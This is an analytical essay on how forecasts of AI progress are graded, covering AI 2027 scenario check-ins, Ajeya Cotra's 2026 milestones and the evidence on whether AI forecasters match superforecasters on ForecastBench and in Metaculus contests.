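In *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, wingspan (2025) judged on 18 July that AI agents were behind the scenario's timeline. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, mostly agreed but said that "mid 2025" meant the end of August, two-thirds of the way through the year. He admitted that the scenario never made this clear.

*Checking in on AI-2027* reached the opposite verdict that autumn, finding the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and the world about one month behind the scenario. It held that every prediction due in August had essentially come true by the end of September. That is too generous, because the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year was 80.9%, below the 85% predicted for the summer.

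In 2026 the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure hid the most important measure, how much AI speeds up AI software research and development (often called uplift), which stood at only 17%. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the newsletter had misread the 17%, which was a pace and not a level of uplift. It was so low mainly because they now thought they had overestimated uplift at the start. Their original estimate predated a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

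As an invented example, suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI made research 1.30 times as fast and predicted 1.60 by the following February. They later decide that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.35 in February. Measured from their original estimate, uplift rose by 0.05 instead of 0.30, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected estimate, it rose by 0.30, or 100% of the predicted pace.

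The critic accepted the explanation and corrected the post. The reply is a fair account of the rate of change, but the error remains. If AI speeds up research less than the authors thought, it has further to go before it can drive the rapid progress in the story. The critic had also cited one of the authors as admitting that AI propaganda was less effective than feared. Kokotajlo pointed out that the admission concerned a different scenario, which he wrote in 2021.

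Another reader of Second Thoughts made a stronger objection to the grading itself. *AI 2027* describes ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden acceleration, so good grades on the ordinary part are little evidence for the acceleration. The newsletter's author had likewise written that people who expect explosive progress and people who don't make similar predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland disagreed, saying that earlier evidence could separate the two views if people looked carefully.

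### The same scenario, ahead of schedule

By summer 2026 the authors put the pace at about 75%, with a range of 70% to 90% depending on the measures and the averaging method. They had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which would raise the figure, and those about late-2025 computing power, which probably lowered it. Their largest miss was on a survey measure of public attention to AI, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better one. They may be right, but forecasters are more likely to look for a better measure after a miss than after a success.

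In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of its own development was five months ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor that high was below 4% even in Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model.

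This is serious evidence for the fast view, but it covers only one quantity, the one closest to the measure that had looked so weak in February. It doesn't mean that the pace of the whole scenario jumped from 75% to above 100%. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up between 1.3 and 3, which the same calculation converts to factors of 1.2 to 2.4. People who hold the fast view can now cite the five-month lead, and those who hold the slow view can cite the 75% figure from the same authors.

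The forecasters have also changed their view of how much progress is enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines automated coding as the point when an AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The date moved partly because a new model impressed Kokotajlo, and he cut the METR task length he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. That may be sensible learning, but it also lowers the threshold that AI progress has to reach.

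### Milestones written down in January

Ajeya Cotra, whose software forecasts for 2026 soon looked too cautious, had published ten other predictions that January. In each of five areas, she named a task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she scored them as of 13 August with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

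| Area | 80% milestone | Verdict | 20% milestone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player after 50 hours | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not yet | A film of festival quality, over ten minutes long | Not yet |
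| Game design | A two-hour visual novel, a simple story game | Probably met | An excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | A paper fit for a top journal | Met "in spirit" |

Writing the tasks down first removed most of the arguments that surrounded Amodei's statement, because it was clear which Olympiad Cotra meant and when the year would end. Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 contest, which settled that milestone. The result would also have counted heavily against Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem if his bet had run one more year.

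Grading still required some judgment. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that AI couldn't yet explain its results well enough to write the paper. Although her prediction had specified a paper written from scratch, she counted it as beaten in spirit because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. A literal grader would say it was still open, so her verdict favors the fast view, though it also makes her own 20% forecast look worse.

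Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count alone is weaker evidence for this. If each milestone had a constant daily chance of arriving until it did, her January probabilities imply about 3.7 successes by 13 August. She counted four, while a strict grader might count only two and a generous one might count five by including the birthday party. Her conclusion also rests on how far ahead AI seemed in mathematics, where the evidence is strongest. She also noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which probably makes them easier for AI than real work.

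### AI models as judges

The models disagreed about whether an AI had organized a birthday party. Fable thought one probably had, without anybody documenting it, while Sol thought probably not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol. Fable also thought at first that AI had met the four-minute video milestone, and several startups did seem to sell such a product. But when Cotra asked for the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around, and she marked the milestone as not yet met.

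So asking for examples was a better test than asking for a verdict. This also fits the trouble Bosse and colleagues had with an AI resolver that relied too readily on search snippets. Both of Fable's doubtful calls leaned towards yes, though two are too few to establish a pattern. Fable had also helped to meet the milestone it was judging, by finishing one of the *Pokémon* games in June.

Other forecasters have given AI models much more freedom. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, dantaylorwatt asked three assistants to give each of his predictions for 2025 a grade and a comment of at most two sentences. ChatGPT gave 8 out of 10 to the forecast that Google would lead in AI video and in generating virtual worlds. With no criteria in the prompt, the assistant has to decide both what leading means and whether Google did it, and readers can't tell from the 8 which judgment lowered the grade.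 A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog (2026) posted ChatGPT's estimate that the world was moving at 70% of the scenario's pace in March 2026, with a range of 60% to 80%. The model had started from the project's own 65% and raised it slightly, so its estimate was hardly independent.

AI Forecast Ledger shows its grading rule for each forecast and has two models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, grade the forecast without seeing the ledger's verdict. This helps guard against factual mistakes, but both models can agree that the number of radiologists grew without being asked whether that number was the right test of what Hinton said.

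## When will AI match the best human forecasters?

Many people have tried to predict when AI models will forecast as accurately as the best humans. As with "general AI", the date depends on how people define the milestone, which here means choosing the human forecasters, the questions and the forecast horizon. Under different definitions, AI matched the best forecasters in 2024, matched them in 2026, or hasn't matched them yet.

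### How ForecastBench works

The most quoted test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each round has 500 questions whose answers nobody knows yet. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, half are "dataset questions", which software generates from published series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question. The two halves count equally. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says the forecasts scored so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

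The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one round in July 2024. AI systems have answered later rounds, with different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

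The published figure, called the Brier Index, puts the result on a scale where higher is better and a constant 50% forecast scores 50:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*))

Here *C* is the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) works through the figures for August 2026. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. With *C* at 0.0769, their index was 75.6.

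In April the same forecasts had an index of 80.3. The markets did worse on newer questions, which raised *C* by 37%. Comparing index figures from different months would therefore wrongly suggest that human skill had declined.

The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. But Dominus found that the average entry does better against the market when the price is near 50%. The pattern is much weaker among strong forecasters, and correcting for it changes the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

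### Level with the superforecasters, with help from the price

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimated that models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

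The institute announced in July 2026 that AI had "likely" matched the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. Its one-sided p-value was 0.41, so a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would do at least this badly 41% of the time. Google DeepMind's system had a p-value of 0.14, which is less consistent with parity. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of parity than finding that there is none, and the institute says the results support parity better than an AI lead.

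The answer differs between dataset and market questions. On dataset questions, AI systems matched the superforecasters in May 2026, and by July 17, some ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. That leaderboard usually includes a system about ten days after it submits its forecasts, so it mostly measures skill over a few days. On market questions, Cassi had an index of 76.6 in August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters. In adjusted scores the lead is 0.005, less than half its standard error. Overall, the superforecasters were still first in July, with an index of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by Lightning Rod, which develops AI forecasters.

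On market questions, forecasters see the market price from ten days before the deadline. Submitting that price unchanged earns an index of 70.9. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than this, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters do significantly better than the price when tested individually, and testing them this way is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it.

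Parity on market questions therefore means that the best AI system and the superforecasters improve on the market price by similar, small amounts. It is much weaker evidence that AI could match people on questions without a market.

### What the expert panel expected

In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel reported forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster predicted 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

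Good Judgment objected to that word in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It complained that the blog post left out a passage from the full report in which forecasters warned that the frozen baseline, the many data-heavy questions and repeated AI attempts would favor AI. Some superforecasters had given an early date because they thought the test favored AI. Another thought the test was hard because the last improvements in calibration and restraint would be "brutally hard" for AI.

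The institute noted in its summary that the milestone's significance "is debated", and the dates it gave were accurate. But Good Judgment is right that a reader could mistake an early date for a high opinion of AI. The superforecasters were forecasting the result of a particular test, and a flaw in the test that helps AI pass is a good reason to forecast an early date.

A question about the *first* AI to outrank the superforecasters will tend to resolve before AI is reliably better than them, because each system tested is another chance for one to come out ahead by luck. Suppose a system is slightly worse than the superforecasters and has a 16% chance of ranking above them by luck. With ten such systems, the chance that at least one does is 83% if their results are independent. The true figure is lower because real systems answer many of the same questions and often use the same underlying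 models.

After the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the 2024 superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams. It cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, the market at a little over 90% and the AI somewhat lower. The cut happened, but the Brier scores differ by only about 0.01, and a 100% forecast would have received an infinite penalty under log scoring if the central bank had held rates.

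Other people think ForecastBench is unfair to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October update objected to comparing one model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. That objection doesn't apply to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If the new group does better than the 2024 one, the date of parity could move later even if no AI system gets worse.

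### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has a fresher human baseline. In each contest, ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus combines each side's forecasts into one. The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. To make the scores easier to interpret, the last column of the table shows how far off a team's forecasts would have to be, randomly too high or too low, to lose by that much on questions where the professionals correctly said 50%.

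| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 22 points |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 20 points |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 27 points |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 29 points |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 8 points |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | 4 points |

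Much of the bots' apparent decline over the first four contests, while AI models were improving quickly, may be noise. Metaculus notes that every contest's interval includes −15, so the bots' true level could have been −15 in all four.

The contests also changed. Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in early 2025, and bots did badly on both. On yes-or-no questions alone they scored −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025, so the new types account for nearly half of the fall from −8.9. The bot "team" in late 2024 was a single bot, but Metaculus then simplified its selection rule and formed the team from the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus also gave the professionals questions that looked harder in late 2024, while in spring 2026 it chose the questions at random.

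These changes don't explain the 2026 jump as easily. The rise from −20.0 to −1.25, reported that September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), is about four times its standard error. Easier questions could account for some of it, because scores bunch near zero when both teams are nearly certain. But real progress probably explains most of it, since the bots had better models and better software around them. All ten of the top independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and for the first time none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten.

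The choice of statistic still matters. In spring 2026 the professionals had the better score on 64% of the 99 shared questions. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. The average scores were close to a tie because the bots' wins were often larger, but counting wins would have suggested a clear human victory. The 64% doesn't prove that the professionals were better, because a slightly more confident team can win most questions narrowly and lose heavily on the few surprises.

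The definition of "AI" matters even more. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the ten best bots but −12.08 for a team of all 274, about as bad as the selected bots' score in 2024. Individual professionals also did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot that summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

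### Why old questions flatter AI

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so many researchers test models on questions with known answers and ask them to forecast as if from an earlier date. The answers can leak in several ways. A model's training data may include text written after the event. A search engine may also return a page that was edited later. For example, a model asked whether a minister will resign may find a biography of the "former minister".

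A small leak of answers can make a model appear to match superforecasters. Suppose superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.110 and the model would average 0.120 without leaks. If leaks reveal the answer to one question in twelve, and the model gives those answers with certainty, its average falls to 0.110. Readers could not tell this from a real improvement by looking at the results.

Leaks can also be indirect. In its own test on past questions, FutureSearch checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches and found no terms that became relevant only after the forecast date. But it could not rule out that the model searched more effectively than older models because its more recent training data covered the news of spring 2026 better, even if that data included no outcomes. A comparison between two models can therefore partly measure which has more recent training data.

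Live contests such as ForecastBench and those run by Metaculus avoid this problem because the answers don't exist yet when the forecasts are made. That makes them better evidence of parity than tests on old questions, even though their samples are smaller and their baselines are frozen or changing.

### Comparing with the market at the same moment

Live tests can still be unfair if the two sides forecast at different times. Suppose a model gives an event 60% on Monday, when the market price implies 50%. News on Thursday pushes the price to 90%, and the event happens. The model's Brier score is 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for Monday's price but much worse than the 0.01 for Friday's. Only the comparison with Monday's price tests the model's judgment.

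Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled hours before the end, so an unadjusted Brier score mixes skill with timing. Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, therefore compares each forecast with the market price at the time, which gives a rough measure of how predictable the event was then.

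Prophet Arena drops every forecast made within three hours of resolution. Accuracy that late depends mostly on access to live news, and every model gets the same search results, so these forecasts would test the search tool. The exclusion makes sense for ranking models against each other, but it also helps them in comparisons with the market. Several models beat the market well before resolution but fell behind near the end, when traders reacted to news faster, and the rule removes the period when the market was strongest.

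Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a gap well within the margin of error. Someone who used GPT-5's forecasts to bet a dollar on each market would have lost about 6 cents per dollar. The models had seen the price before forecasting, and 76% of the events were about sports. These results show that AI could keep up with a betting market in 2025, but they don't include a comparison with superforecasters.

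### Several dates for one milestone

The evidence gives different dates for different definitions of a match.

| What counts as matching the best human forecasters | When it happened |
|---|---|
| No statistically significant gap in a Metaculus contest | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions | May 2026 |
| Ahead of superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions | 29 June 2026 |
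| Ahead of superforecasters on ForecastBench overall | Not by mid-July 2026 |
| Ahead of the professionals in a Metaculus contest | Not by summer 2026 |

The first definition is the worst, because a small or noisy contest makes it easier to meet. Bots met it at the end of 2024 while trailing by 8.9 points, then failed it in the next two contests. Forecasters can therefore cite its results for either the fast view, using the 2024 contest, or the slow view, using the last two rows.

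Opinion among people who follow these contests has changed quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says AI is close to matching the best human forecasters, a year after arguing that it couldn't compete with them. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the public standings support this change of view. On 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both people and bots. Alexander went further in November, writing that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. The summer results support "equals", at least for the best bots as a team, but not "beats", since professionals took the top four individual places.

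It is therefore well supported that the best AI systems match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within days or a few months, especially when there is published data or a market price to start from. Parity is less certain for one-off events without a market, and Alexander considers conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, an open challenge. There is hardly any evidence for horizons of several years. The 2024 superforecasters answered 90 market questions, and about a third of them, those with the longest horizons, were still open two years later, so neither the superforecasters' nor the market's answers on those have a score yet.
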